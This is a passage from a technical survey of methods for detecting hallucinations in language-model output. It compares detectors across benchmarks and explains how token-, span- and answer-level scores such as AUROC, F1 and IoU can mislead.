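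They then counted such errors for nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and a set of science questions called SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. For example, if a small model makes 100 self-consistent errors out of 500 and a large one makes 100 out of 200, the share rises from 20% to 50%.

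To compare the two kinds, Tan and colleagues made separate test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.93 |
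| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition, since the score is zero when all the samples agree and no right answer can score lower. It is more informative that P(True) and the probes also do worse, because they don't depend on disagreement between samples. Self-consistent errors seem to resemble knowledge more than other errors do inside the model as well.

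A standard test mixes the two kinds. If a share $w$ of the wrong answers are self-consistent and the right answers are the same in both comparisons, the overall score is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = w \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{self-consistent}} + (1-w) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{inconsistent}}$$

With the figures above, semantic entropy's overall AUROC would be 0.84 if 20% of the errors were self-consistent and 0.72 if half were. Semantic entropy could therefore score lower on a better model even if it detected each kind of error equally well on both models. Reporting a separate AUROC for each kind of error would show this, and it needs no new labels because the samples already exist.

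The last row of the table shows a partial remedy. A second model, Qwen2.5-14B, takes the question and Llama's answer as input, and a probe of Qwen's internal state gives another score. This works because different models often make different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B is five times larger, though, so the overlap may be low partly because it makes fewer errors overall. Two models of similar size could share more errors.

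### Summaries, mathematics and code

A detector's results on even a varied set of questions might not predict how it performs on other kinds of text. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, eight of them for question answering in English. The others cover summaries, answers written from retrieved documents, mathematics, science problems, code, calls to software tools, and multiple-choice questions in many languages. Every detector worked from the same generated responses, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each response as a whole.

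The table shows AUROC scores for six of the detectors on Llama 3.1 8B. SAPLMA and PRISM are probes trained on labelled answers, and SelfCheckGPT checks whether other samples contradict the response. EigenScore measures how far the samples spread out in the model's internal state. The last row shows how closely the ranking of all the detectors on each task matches their ranking on question answering, calculated from their published scores.

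| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Mathematics | Code | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| EigenScore | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
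| Spearman correlation with the question-answering ranking | – | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

For this model, the detectors ranked in a similar order on question answering as on summaries, mathematics and tool calls, but not on code. EigenScore ranked fourteenth of 17 entries (two are versions of SelfCheckGPT) on question answering and first on code. The correlation with the question-answering ranking was also low for science problems and the multilingual questions, at 0.38 each.

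Results for the other three models support the finding about code, where the correlation with question answering was between -0.10 and 0.49. They are less reassuring about summaries, where the correlation was 0.47 for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. EigenScore did not succeed on code with every model, ranking second and fourth for two of them but fourteenth for Qwen3-14B.

Detectors can rank similarly on two tasks but perform much worse on one of them. The best detector on summaries for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.82 on question answering, and no detector exceeded 0.70 on summaries for any of the four models. Marking errors could account for part of the difference, since GPT-4o-mini had to label a whole summary as sound or unsound.

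The strong results for trained probes also need some caution, because Li and colleagues divided each dataset into training, validation and test parts, so a probe could learn from the same kinds of questions it was tested on. Seo and colleagues found shortcuts in this setting. Semantic entropy did not have this advantage. It also used only five samples per question instead of the usual ten, which may be one reason it did so much worse here than in the *Nature* paper.

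Using GPT-4o-mini to mark code is another weakness, because a program can look right and still fail when it runs. Ielanskyi and colleagues avoided this by using unit tests, which run the code and check its output. They also used COLLIE, a dataset of writing tasks with exact requirements that a program can verify. They found that EigenScore and G-NLL, the score that needs only one answer, did well on code. The ranking of scores on code therefore seems to differ from the ranking on question answering, even with exact labels.

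Two of their other tests measure uncertainty without checking whether an answer is right. One checks whether a method gives higher uncertainty to questions unlike those the model learned from, including questions with no known answer and questions that the supplied passage can't answer. The other checks whether uncertainty rises as more of the words in a passage are shuffled. In the shuffling test, answer length was a very strong indicator of how much the passage had been shuffled.

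These tests don't need a judge, but a good score on them is weaker evidence that a method can find hallucinations. A garbled passage should raise the model's uncertainty, but the model may still find the right answer in it. Whether a question has a known answer is a property of the question, so a classifier could learn to predict it without any information about the model. Seo and colleagues make this objection to an earlier dataset of unanswerable questions.

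Ielanskyi and colleagues combined their results using Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their game results. Each comparison of two methods on one model and dataset counts as a game, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one of winning. No method led on every task, and simple methods were often competitive, especially outside question answering.

They also concluded that adjusting for answer length was harmful almost everywhere except in the shuffling test. But in their question-answering results, semantic entropy reached the top three far more often with the adjustment than without it. The difference might arise because Elo ratings count every comparison, not only top-three places. Still, the conclusion needs more support before developers drop the adjustment.

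### The case for question answering

Most of the evidence against the standard test also comes from question answering. Goloburda and colleagues could separate ambiguity from missing knowledge because a question is easy to rewrite without changing its topic. They call question answering a controlled setting for this reason, but warn that uncertainty may behave differently in summaries or translations. Tan and colleagues could identify self-consistent errors because 16 short answers are much easier to compare than 16 essays. Several of the problems can therefore be solved within question answering, for example by testing on new subjects, removing ambiguous questions, and scoring repeated errors separately.

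Question answering is also a sensible first test because it is easy to run and repeat, and its labels are easier to check than those for long text. If a method can't tell whether a single name is the right answer, few developers would trust it with a page containing dozens of claims. The argument is weaker for code. A developer who had used question answering to choose a detector for Llama 3.1 8B would probably have rejected EigenScore, which did best on code.

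## Can scores at the two levels be compared?

If one detector has a span-level F1 of 0.53 and another has an answer-level AUROC of 0.79, these scores don't show which detector is better, and no formula converts one score into the other. Even when both scores are F1, a single detector can score several times higher at one level than at the other on the same responses.

### From the answer down to its words

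Suppose a 200-word answer contains 8 false words, and a detector correctly flags the whole answer. If we spread that flag over every word, it covers the 8 false words and 192 sound ones:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{8}{200} = 0.04 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{8}{8} = 1 \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.04 \times 1}{0.04 + 1} \approx 0.08$$

The detector classified the answer correctly, but its word-level F1 is 0.08. If 100 of the words had been false, the same flag would have scored 0.67. The word-level score depends on how much of the answer is false, which the detector did not estimate.

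A detector that flags individual words can classify an answer correctly and still get any word-level score from 0 to 1. A detector that flags exactly the 8 false words gets an F1 of 1, and one that flags 8 correct words instead gets 0, but both correctly identify the answer as hallucinated.

Published results show the same gap. *RAGTruth* reports F1 at both levels for the same responses, and so does *LettuceDetect*. These are the scores, out of 100, on the restaurant overviews:

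| Detector | Whole responses | Characters in marked spans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 77.4 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 78.3 | 28.2 |
| RAGTruth model | 88.1 | 53.5 |
| LettuceDetect | 88.5 | 60.0 |

The two prompted models are less than a point apart on whole responses, but GPT-4-turbo scores almost twice as high on spans. Its response-level recall was 100% and its precision was 64.3%. A detector that flagged every overview would get the same result if 64.3% of them contained errors, so GPT-4-turbo's response-level score of 78.3 may not reflect any ability to distinguish overviews with errors from those without.

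### From the words up to the answer

Going the other way, the usual rule is that one flagged token condemns the answer. If a detector wrongly flags each sound token with probability $a$, and these false alarms are independent, the chance that it condemns a clean answer of $n$ tokens is:

$$1 - (1-a)^n$$

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of correct tokens, independently of one another, it will flag at least one token in about 3% of hallucination-free 3-token answers and about 73% of hallucination-free 130-token answers. The second length is realistic, since RAGTruth responses average 131 words. To wrongly flag only 3% of the 130-token answers, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one token in 4,300.

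Real false alarms probably come in clusters, because a detector that flags part of a name is likely to flag the rest of it. If they always came in blocks of five tokens, a 130-token answer would have only 26 chances of a false alarm, and the 73% would fall to 23%. We therefore can't work out from the token-level rate alone how many clean answers a detector would flag. The larger TokenHD detector by Min, Pang and colleagues flags 1.3% of the tokens in clean Math-500 solutions, but those tokens could be spread across almost all the solutions or concentrated in a few.

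The same rule raises recall. A detector that catches each false token only 30% of the time would catch at least one of eight about 94% of the time, again assuming independence. A detector can also flag a faulty answer by chance. If it flagged 1% of tokens at random, it would flag 73% of 130-token answers, whether faulty or clean.

### Maximum, mean or product

A detector can also combine its token scores into one number for the answer and apply a threshold to that. *HD-NDEs* (2025) gives formulas for two common ways to do this with token probabilities. For a sentence of $J$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_J$:

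$$\text{maximum} = \max_j\,(-\ln p_j) \qquad \text{mean} = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \ln p_j$$

The quantity $-\ln p_j$ is higher for less likely tokens. Adding it up without dividing by $J$ gives the negative logarithm of the product of the probabilities. Three invented answers show how much the choice matters:

| Answer | Maximum | Mean | Sum (from the product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.61 | 1.82 |
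| B: 30 tokens, 29 at 0.9 and one at 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.16 | 4.66 |
| C: 30 tokens, all at 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 6.69 |

The maximum ties answers A and B as the most uncertain, the mean ranks A as the most uncertain and B as the least, and the product ranks C as the most uncertain and A as the least. All three methods use the same token probabilities, so a detector's answer-level AUROC depends partly on which method is used.

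Using the highest token score as the score for the whole answer tends to give longer answers higher hallucination scores, even when every token is correct. If a detector gave correct tokens uniformly random scores between 0 and 1, the highest score would average 0.75 for a 3-token answer and 0.99 for a 130-token answer.

Taking the maximum token score is less error-prone over a short span. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as a model writes, then scored each name, date or citation by its highest-scoring token. In their example, "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong, and averaging over the phrase would dilute the signal from that token.

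*The First Token Knows* (2026) describes a method that uses only one token. It skips any spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", then takes the 100 most likely candidates for the first meaningful token and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If $H$ is the entropy of these probabilities, the confidence score is:

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

If the model is evenly split between two candidates, $H$ is 0.69 and the confidence is 0.85. Measuring confidence this way makes sense for a reply such as "Warsaw", where the first token commits the model to an answer. In the earlier sentence about Marie Curie's prizes, the first token would be "Marie", which is unrelated to whether both prizes were in physics.

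For very short answers, the two levels are almost the same. On TriviaQA, Obeso and colleagues labelled only the entity that answered the question. But good results on short answers don't guarantee good results on long ones. Their probes trained on long responses also worked well on short answers, while probes trained only on short answers did less well on long text than those trained on it.

### How the share of errors affects each score

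The average share of hallucinated words in Huang and Lane's benchmark ranges from 3.0% for RAGTruth summaries to 46.6% for the summaries from Zhou and colleagues. Suppose that a detector catches 80% of false words and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, whatever the dataset. Its scores, with all words counted together, would be:

| Share of words hallucinated | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 from flagging every word |
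|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (RAGTruth summaries) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 13.6% (translations) | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 46.6% (summaries from Zhou and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

F1 rises from 0.32 to 0.84 although the detector is no better at detecting hallucinations. An F1 of 0.50 would be a good result on the first dataset, but on the last it would be lower than the score from flagging everything.

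The PsiloQA model shows how this can mislead. On the summaries from Zhou and colleagues, it had the second-highest span F1 of the five detectors, at 0.547, with a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.89. Since 91% of those summaries contain a hallucination, a detector that flagged every word of every summary would average about 0.47 precision and 0.91 recall. The model apparently did little more than flag every word.

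The precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold, has the same problem. Random scores give an area under the curve about equal to the share of hallucinated items, so the baseline would be 0.03 on the first dataset and 0.47 on the last. In an answer-level test, the baseline would be the share of wrong answers.

AUROC avoids this because it compares false items with sound ones regardless of how many there are of each. The invented detector's yes-or-no flags have an AUROC of 0.85 in all three rows of the table. But AUROC does depend on which sound items are included. Obeso and colleagues compare hallucinated entities with supported ones and leave out the words in between. Suppose a detector has an entity-level AUROC of 0.70, and the comparison is then widened to include four neutral words, such as "the", for every supported entity. If these words always score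 lower than the hallucinated entities, the AUROC rises to 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.94, although the detector is no better at telling supported entities from hallucinated ones.

Token-level AUROC also depends on whether the compared tokens come from the same response. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) reports it both across the whole dataset and within each response. Suppose one ten-token response has five false tokens and another has none, and a detector gives every token 0.9 in the first response and 0.1 in the second. Across both responses its AUROC is 0.83, because all the false tokens score higher than the ten correct tokens in the second response. Within the first response it is 0.5, because the false and correct tokens have the same score, and within the second it is undefined, because there are no false tokens to compare. A detector can therefore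 get a high token-level AUROC over a whole dataset by identifying only which responses contain errors, not where the errors are.

### Pooling, averaging and clean examples

Researchers can calculate F1 once from the words of all the responses together, which gives long responses more weight, or calculate it for each response and average the results, which weights every response equally. The choice also affects the hallucination rate. Huang and Lane give an overall rate of 10.8%, which is the 10.5 hallucinated words in an average response divided by its 97.1 words. Their figures for the six tasks imply that averaging the rates of individual responses would give about 21%, because each of the many short summaries from Zhou and colleagues would then count as much as an answer ten times as long.

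Averaging F1 across examples also requires a rule for clean examples, the ones with no marked error. F1 for a clean example is zero if the detector flags anything, and undefined (zero divided by zero) if it flags nothing. Suppose a test has 100 responses of 100 words each. Eighty are clean, and the other 20 contain five false words each. A detector finds all five false words in 10 of the faulty responses, finds none in the other 10, and flags five correct words in each of 4 clean responses.

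| Scoring rule | This detector | A detector that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all words | 0.59 | 0 |
| Average all responses; a clean one earns 1 if nothing is flagged | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Average all responses; a clean one always earns 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average the faulty responses only | 0.50 | 0 |

Huang and Lane write in an appendix on metrics that they also chose F1 because several detectors produce no scores from which to calculate AUROC. The appendix gives no rule for clean examples, but their results suggest that they used the rule in the second row of the table. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.13 on clean examples without reasoning and 0.67 with it, which would be impossible if clean examples always earned zero. If flagging nothing earns 1, the model flagged nothing in 13% of clean examples without reasoning and 67% with it.

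The scores of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open reasoning model, also fit this reading. With an automatically improved prompt, it scored 0.36 on the restaurant overviews, and its precision, recall and sentence-level F1 were also 0.36. A detector that flagged almost nothing would produce this pattern, because every measure would equal the share of clean overviews. That share is about 36% if GPT-4-turbo did flag every overview in the original RAGTruth test. GPT-5-mini without reasoning scored only 0.32 on these overviews, although it found more than half of the marked text on average. Under this rule, a detector that finds errors can score lower than one that flags almost nothing.

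The convention probably explains much of the difference between the span scores that Huang and Lane report for two detectors and the scores in the papers that introduced them:

| Task | RAGTruth model, original | RAGTruth model, SHAM-Bench | LettuceDetect, original | LettuceDetect, SHAM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.582 | 0.865 | 0.644 | 0.833 |
| Restaurant overviews | 0.535 | 0.654 | 0.600 | 0.614 |
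| Summaries | 0.388 | 0.835 | 0.446 | 0.695 |

The original F1 scores equal the harmonic mean of the reported precision and recall, as expected from pooled counts, but those in SHAM-Bench do not. On Mu-SHROOM, for instance, the RAGTruth model's precision of 0.37 and recall of 0.76 have a harmonic mean of 0.50, but its reported F1 is 0.435. This can happen when F1 is calculated for each example and then averaged. The increases are also smallest for the restaurant overviews, the task with the fewest clean responses and so the fewest examples on which it is easy to score well.

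The scores may also differ because the original papers count characters while SHAM-Bench counts tokens, and because SHAM-Bench has 875 of the 900 test answers for question answering. LettuceDetect is ahead on all three tasks in its own paper, but the RAGTruth model is ahead on all three in SHAM-Bench. The LettuceDetect paper uses its own span scorer because RAGTruth's published code did not include one. Which detector does better on RAGTruth will remain uncertain until someone runs both detectors through both scorers.

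Min, Pang and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting scores for faulty and clean solutions separately. This takes two numbers instead of one, but readers can see that a detector that flags nothing fails on the faulty solutions.

### Overlap and rank correlation in Mu-SHROOM

The Mu-SHROOM competition sets the intersection over union (IoU) to 1 if neither the detector nor the annotators marked any text in an answer, and to 0 if only one of them did (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025, *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*).

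A detector that marks every character gets an IoU equal to the share of characters that annotators marked. Wastl and colleagues report this baseline for ten languages, with an average of 37.5% and a range from 18.5% for Spanish to 53.7% for Swedish. When they simply asked GPT-4o-mini to find the hallucinated spans, it averaged 50.4% but did not beat the baseline in Chinese, French or Swedish. Its score for Swedish (52.6%) is higher than its score for Spanish (40.5%), but the Spanish score is 22 points above the baseline and the Swedish score is about a point below.

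Small processing choices also affect IoU. Wastl and colleagues turned their token labels into word labels by majority vote, which raised average IoU on their validation data from 39.5% to 40.4%. In Hindi it rose by six points, though each language had only about 50 validation answers. *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* raised the IoU of its token classifier by lowering the decision threshold below 0.5. Extra flags lower IoU less when much of the text is hallucinated, so the same threshold might do badly on mostly clean text. The paper calls for testing its methods on a balanced dataset with many more clean answers.

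IoU and F1 can rank detectors differently when scores are averaged over several texts, although Huang and Lane expect similar rankings because each score rises with the other for a given text. Suppose one detector has an IoU of 1 on the first of two answers and 0 on the second, while another has 0.45 on both. The first detector has the higher average IoU (0.50 against 0.45), but the second has the higher average F1 (0.62 against 0.50).

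Mu-SHROOM's other measure, Spearman correlation, needs no threshold, so lowering a detector's threshold can improve its IoU without affecting its correlation. Unlike AUROC, the correlation is also higher when a detector ranks text that most annotators marked above text that only one marked. It is undefined when the same share of annotators marked every character, as in an answer that nobody marked, so it too needs a rule for answers with no marked text.

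### Differences that rescoring can't fix

Even if researchers agreed on one unit and one scoring rule, their tests could still measure different abilities, for example because they give detectors different evidence. When the ATLANTIS team gave Gemini 1.5 Pro relevant Wikipedia passages, its IoU in English rose from 0.40 to 0.57. Many question-answering tests of uncertainty methods provide no such passages.

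Access to the writing model also affects whether scores can be compared. Huang and Lane left out every detector that needs the writing model's internal states or further samples from it, so SHAM-Bench has no results for semantic entropy or for probes. A researcher could run a second model over the finished text and use its probabilities instead, but these describe the second model's uncertainty.

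| Test | What counts as a hallucination | Evidence available to the detector | Who wrote the text | Writer's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RAGTruth* | Text that the supplied context contradicts or doesn't support, even if true | The same context | Six models from 2023 | Only by rerunning the four open models |
| Mu-SHROOM | Text that annotators marked after checking Wikipedia | The question; teams can search for more | 38 models | Supplied with the answers, as token scores |
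| SHAM-Bench, by Huang and Lane | Depends on the source dataset | The original source, or text that GPT-5 found | Chatbots and older systems | Not used |
| TokenHD, by Min, Pang and colleagues | A wrong calculation, inference or fact | The problem | GPT-4o-mini in the main tests | Not used |
| Long responses, by Obeso and colleagues | An entity that a web search doesn't support | None beyond the model's internal state | Usually the model that the probe monitors | Available |
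| Question answering, by Farquhar and colleagues | An answer that doesn't match the reference | None, with passages withheld | The model under test | Available, though one version needs only samples |

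## Can uncertainty methods locate an error?

A low token probability might mark the point where an answer goes wrong. Tests that label only whole answers can't show whether it does, so researchers have tried uncertainty methods on text with labels for entities, tokens and claims. The results depend heavily on which model computed the probabilities and on where a token falls within an error.

### Token scores on ChatGPT's biographies

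Yeh and colleagues built HalluEntity from 183 biographies that ChatGPT had written for FActScore. After they removed refusals, 157 biographies remained, with 18,785 entities, of which 15% are hallucinated. They tested five methods that score every token and averaged the scores within each entity:

- Likelihood is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token in the text.
- Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.
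- Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) compares alternative tokens that keep the meaning with alternatives that contradict it.
- SAR multiplies the likelihood score by how much the sentence's meaning changes when the token is removed.
- Focus scores only keywords, such as names, and adds part of the score of earlier tokens that the model attends to.

These results use probabilities from Llama 3 8B and, for each method, the threshold that gives the best F1. The last column follows from the precision, the recall and the 15% hallucination rate.

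| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 | Entities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 62% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 76% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 29% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 26% |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that likelihood, entropy and CCP over-predict hallucinations. This is partly a result of choosing the threshold that maximizes F1. If scores were random, flagging every entity would give the best F1, which is 0.26 here. Any weak ranking therefore has high recall and low precision at its best F1. The AUROC of 0.57 is stronger evidence that these scores barely separate false entities from correct ones.

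Uncertainty methods can misplace errors partly because a token can be improbable when nothing is wrong. "Marie Curie was" could continue with "born", "a" or "the", and all three could lead to a true sentence. In HalluEntity, 9% of the first six words of a sentence are hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. Likelihood, however, produces more false alarms at the start of sentences and misses more errors at the end. Names also cause false alarms. For example, Focus flagged "American" and "A Bronx Tale" in a biography where both were correct.

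Some of Focus's lead may come from its keyword filter. HalluEntity counts neutral words as not hallucinated, and Focus gives a score of zero to words outside its keyword list, so it ranks many non-hallucinated entities lowest without any information about whether they are true. Adding the same filter to plain likelihood would show how much the filter contributes.

The choice of method mattered more than the choice of model. Of the five methods, Focus scored highest in every family among the 17 models tested, while using a larger version of a model usually improved a score by less than 0.01. All five methods did badly on the biographies with the fewest errors, where F1 was about 0.2.

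### When another model supplies the probabilities

Yeh and colleagues used proxy scoring, which means that the 17 models supplying the token probabilities had not written the biographies. Llama's likelihood for a word in ChatGPT's text measures how predictable the word is to Llama. That likelihood can be low for a true birthplace that Llama never learned or a phrasing it would not use, and high for a false birthplace if both models learned the same mistake.

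In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) argue that this practice biases the measured performance, because a fixed text can differ greatly from what the proxy would have generated. They were criticizing an earlier study, but the objection applies equally to HalluEntity.

HalluEntity therefore shows that raw probabilities from other models are poor at finding ChatGPT's errors, but ChatGPT's own probabilities might have done better. The finding about model size is also limited to proxy models. The token probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter model were hardly better than those of smaller models at revealing another model's mistakes.

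Proxy scoring is still relevant to developers who use a commercial model that doesn't provide probabilities. To measure its effect, a researcher could score the same labelled text with the model that wrote it and then with another model. RAGTruth would suit this test because four of its six models are open.

### The first false token and the ones after it

In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh avoided proxy scoring by running each response from RAGTruth's four open models back through the model that wrote it. The responses contain 6,857 hallucinated spans, with a median length of six to eight tokens depending on the model. Snel and Oh compared the tokens at each position in these spans with all the tokens outside them.

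Entropy and perplexity reached an AUROC of nearly 0.8 for the first token of a span. For later tokens, every signal tested scored only slightly above 0.5. The pattern was similar for all four models and for the second and later spans in a response.

Each word's probability depends on the preceding text, including any errors in it. Suppose a model writes "Marie Curie was born in Paris, the capital of France". It might give "Paris" a probability of only 0.1. Once "Paris" is in the text, "capital" might get 0.8 and "France" 0.99, just as they would in a true sentence about Paris. The probabilities of these later words therefore don't show that the sentence contains an error.

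This can make a useful signal look nearly useless. In a seven-token span, if the first token has an AUROC of 0.80 and the other six have 0.52 each, the AUROC for all seven together is:

$$\frac{0.80 + 6 \times 0.52}{7} = 0.56$$

The result also shows that proxy scoring can't be the only reason for weak token-level scores, because here the probabilities came from the models that wrote the text.

However, the 0.8 may overstate how well entropy detects falsehood. The tokens outside the spans include many predictable ones, such as the second half of a true name, while the first token of a name may be hard to predict whether the name is true or false. Snel and Oh checked for position effects by grouping sound tokens by their place in the response, but this doesn't answer the objection. Comparing the first tokens of false names with those of true names would address it directly.

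They also reversed any signal whose average AUROC was below 0.5, so a score slightly above 0.5 for later tokens may mean nothing. The AUROC for first tokens, computed within each response, varied widely, so the signals would be hard to rely on for a single answer.

### Probes trained on token labels

The first token in a marked span is not always the wrong one. In the "born in 2002" example from Obeso and colleagues, a probe required to score every token in the span highly would have to treat "born" as false. To avoid this, they gradually change the target during training. At first, every token in a false entity counts as a positive example. Later, the probe only needs to give a high score to at least one token in each false entity and low scores to all the tokens in a true one.

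Training on labels seems to help. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on token labels for long answers, clearly outperformed token entropy and perplexity. Those two scores were not trained on labels, so the comparison measures the value of the labels as well as that of the model's internal state.

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained probes to distinguish the first token of a false span from the later ones. They tested five probe designs on text from three small models. Two of the models answered questions from PsiloQA, and the third model's text came from RAGTruth's question-answering responses. The table gives the best F1 among the five designs. The number in brackets is the F1 from assigning every token to the class being scored.

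| Writing model | First tokens, share of text | First tokens, best F1 | Later tokens, share of text | Later tokens, best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 2.4% | 0.35 (0.05) | 27% | 0.50 (0.42) |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2.2% | 0.34 (0.04) | 57% | 0.80 (0.73) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 0.28 (0.01) | 5% | 0.46 (0.10) |

The 0.80 for TinyLlama is the highest score, but it is only slightly better than flagging everything. The probes beat that baseline by much more on first tokens. The AUROC scores for SmolLM2 show the same pattern, at 0.90 for first tokens and 0.72 for later ones with the simplest probe. An earlier method based on attention weights, which Gupta and Buscaldi adapted to the task, scored slightly higher on first tokens, at 0.93.

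A high AUROC is less useful when the target is this rare. The design with the best precision for SmolLM2 found only 23% of the first tokens, and nearly half of its alarms were false. The test for Mistral had only 57 first tokens, so its scores are very uncertain.

Gupta and Buscaldi also report that a probe of a different model, even a smaller one, can match or beat a probe of the writing model at finding where errors start. This suggests that a developer with labelled examples may not need access to the writing model. The finding doesn't make the raw probabilities in HalluEntity more reliable, because a trained probe can learn how the reading model's internal state relates to another model's errors, while raw probabilities aren't corrected in this way.

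*SpanUQ* (2026) describes a detector that learns to find span boundaries and score the spans at the same time, and reports an AUROC above 0.93. Because the detector helps choose the spans, this figure may not be comparable with one for fixed tokens or entities.

### Claims in the LM-Polygraph benchmark

Vashurin and colleagues tested uncertainty methods on both whole outputs and claims. For whole outputs they used seven datasets, covering question answering, multiple-choice questions, arithmetic, translation and summarization. For claims they used biographies in English, Arabic, Russian and Chinese. The pipeline for claims has four steps:

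1. The model under test writes a biography of each of 100 famous people, and the program saves its token probabilities.
2. GPT-4 splits each biography into claims and identifies the tokens that each claim came from. This fails for about 5% of claims, which the test leaves out.
3. GPT-4 labels each claim as supported, unsupported or unknown. The test also leaves out the unknown ones, at most 8%.
4. The uncertainty method combines the token scores within each claim, and the researchers check how well these scores predict the labels.

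The model's own probabilities are available for every text, so the test doesn't need to use another model's probabilities as a proxy. But every new model needs new labels, which come from GPT-4. In a check against human labels, GPT-4 correctly labeled 98% of 97 English claims and 89% of the claims in each of the other languages. The claims were about famous people, which probably helped, so the labels might be less accurate for obscure people.

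CCP did best. It tries to separate doubt about a fact from doubt about what to mention next. Suppose that after "Marie Curie was born in", a model gives these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | Compared with "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.30 | Same meaning |
| Warszawa (the Polish name) | 0.10 | Same meaning |
| Paris | 0.10 | Contradiction |
| 1867 | 0.50 | Neither |

The likelihood of "Warsaw" is only 0.30, mostly because the model might have given the year instead. CCP ignores the year and asks how much of the remaining probability agrees with "Warsaw":

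$$\frac{0.30 + 0.10}{0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10} = 0.80$$

A separate language model judges which alternatives agree and which contradict.

On English claims by Mistral 7B, CCP had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the probability of the claim's tokens and 0.62 for P(True). It also scored highest on the English and Arabic biographies by Jais and on the Russian biographies. In Chinese, it tied with P(True) at 0.61, while claim probability was close to chance at 0.51.

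### MUCH

Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) built *MUCH* as a claim-level benchmark for other researchers to reuse without regenerating the text. They had four open models answer English, French, Spanish and German questions from Mu-SHROOM. The dataset has 4,873 answers with 20,751 labelled claims.

For each token, it also stores the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, for the 24 most likely candidates at that position. One probability per token is enough to calculate likelihood, but entropy and CCP also require the alternatives. With these logits, anyone can test a new method of this kind on the writing model's own scores, without proxy scoring.

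A program divides the answers into claims, starting a new one at punctuation marks and at common words such as "was" and "in". It would split "The first Carolingian king was Clovis" into "The first Carolingian king" and "was Clovis", of which only the second is wrong. These pieces average about five tokens and often can't be checked alone, so they are closer to short spans than to the claims in FActScore. Splitting is fast, taking only 0.2% of the time needed to generate the answers.

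GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled every claim independently, using passages from the relevant Wikipedia page. Dentan and colleagues kept an answer only if the two models agreed on all its claims, which removed about a quarter of the answers. Two people then labelled 200 of the remaining answers and agreed closely with the models, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.85.

This filter makes the benchmark easier than real text. A long answer has more chances to cause a disagreement, and the discarded answers averaged 8.5 claims, twice the 4.3 of those that remained. (The paper gives 5.3 for the discarded answers, but its counts show that this is the average for all answers before filtering.)

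CCP again came first, but took longer to run than the models took to write the answers:

| Method | AUROC | Running time, compared with generation |
|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.772 | 124% |
| SAR | 0.746 | 22% |
| Entropy | 0.737 | 0.5% |
| Likelihood | 0.732 | 0.5% |

For most developers, a gain of 0.035 over entropy probably doesn't justify more than doubling the total computing time. None of these methods is accurate enough to mark errors reliably. When Dentan and colleagues set CCP's threshold so that 80% of the flagged claims were false, it flagged only 23.5% of the false claims.

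### Do the leaders in question answering also lead here?

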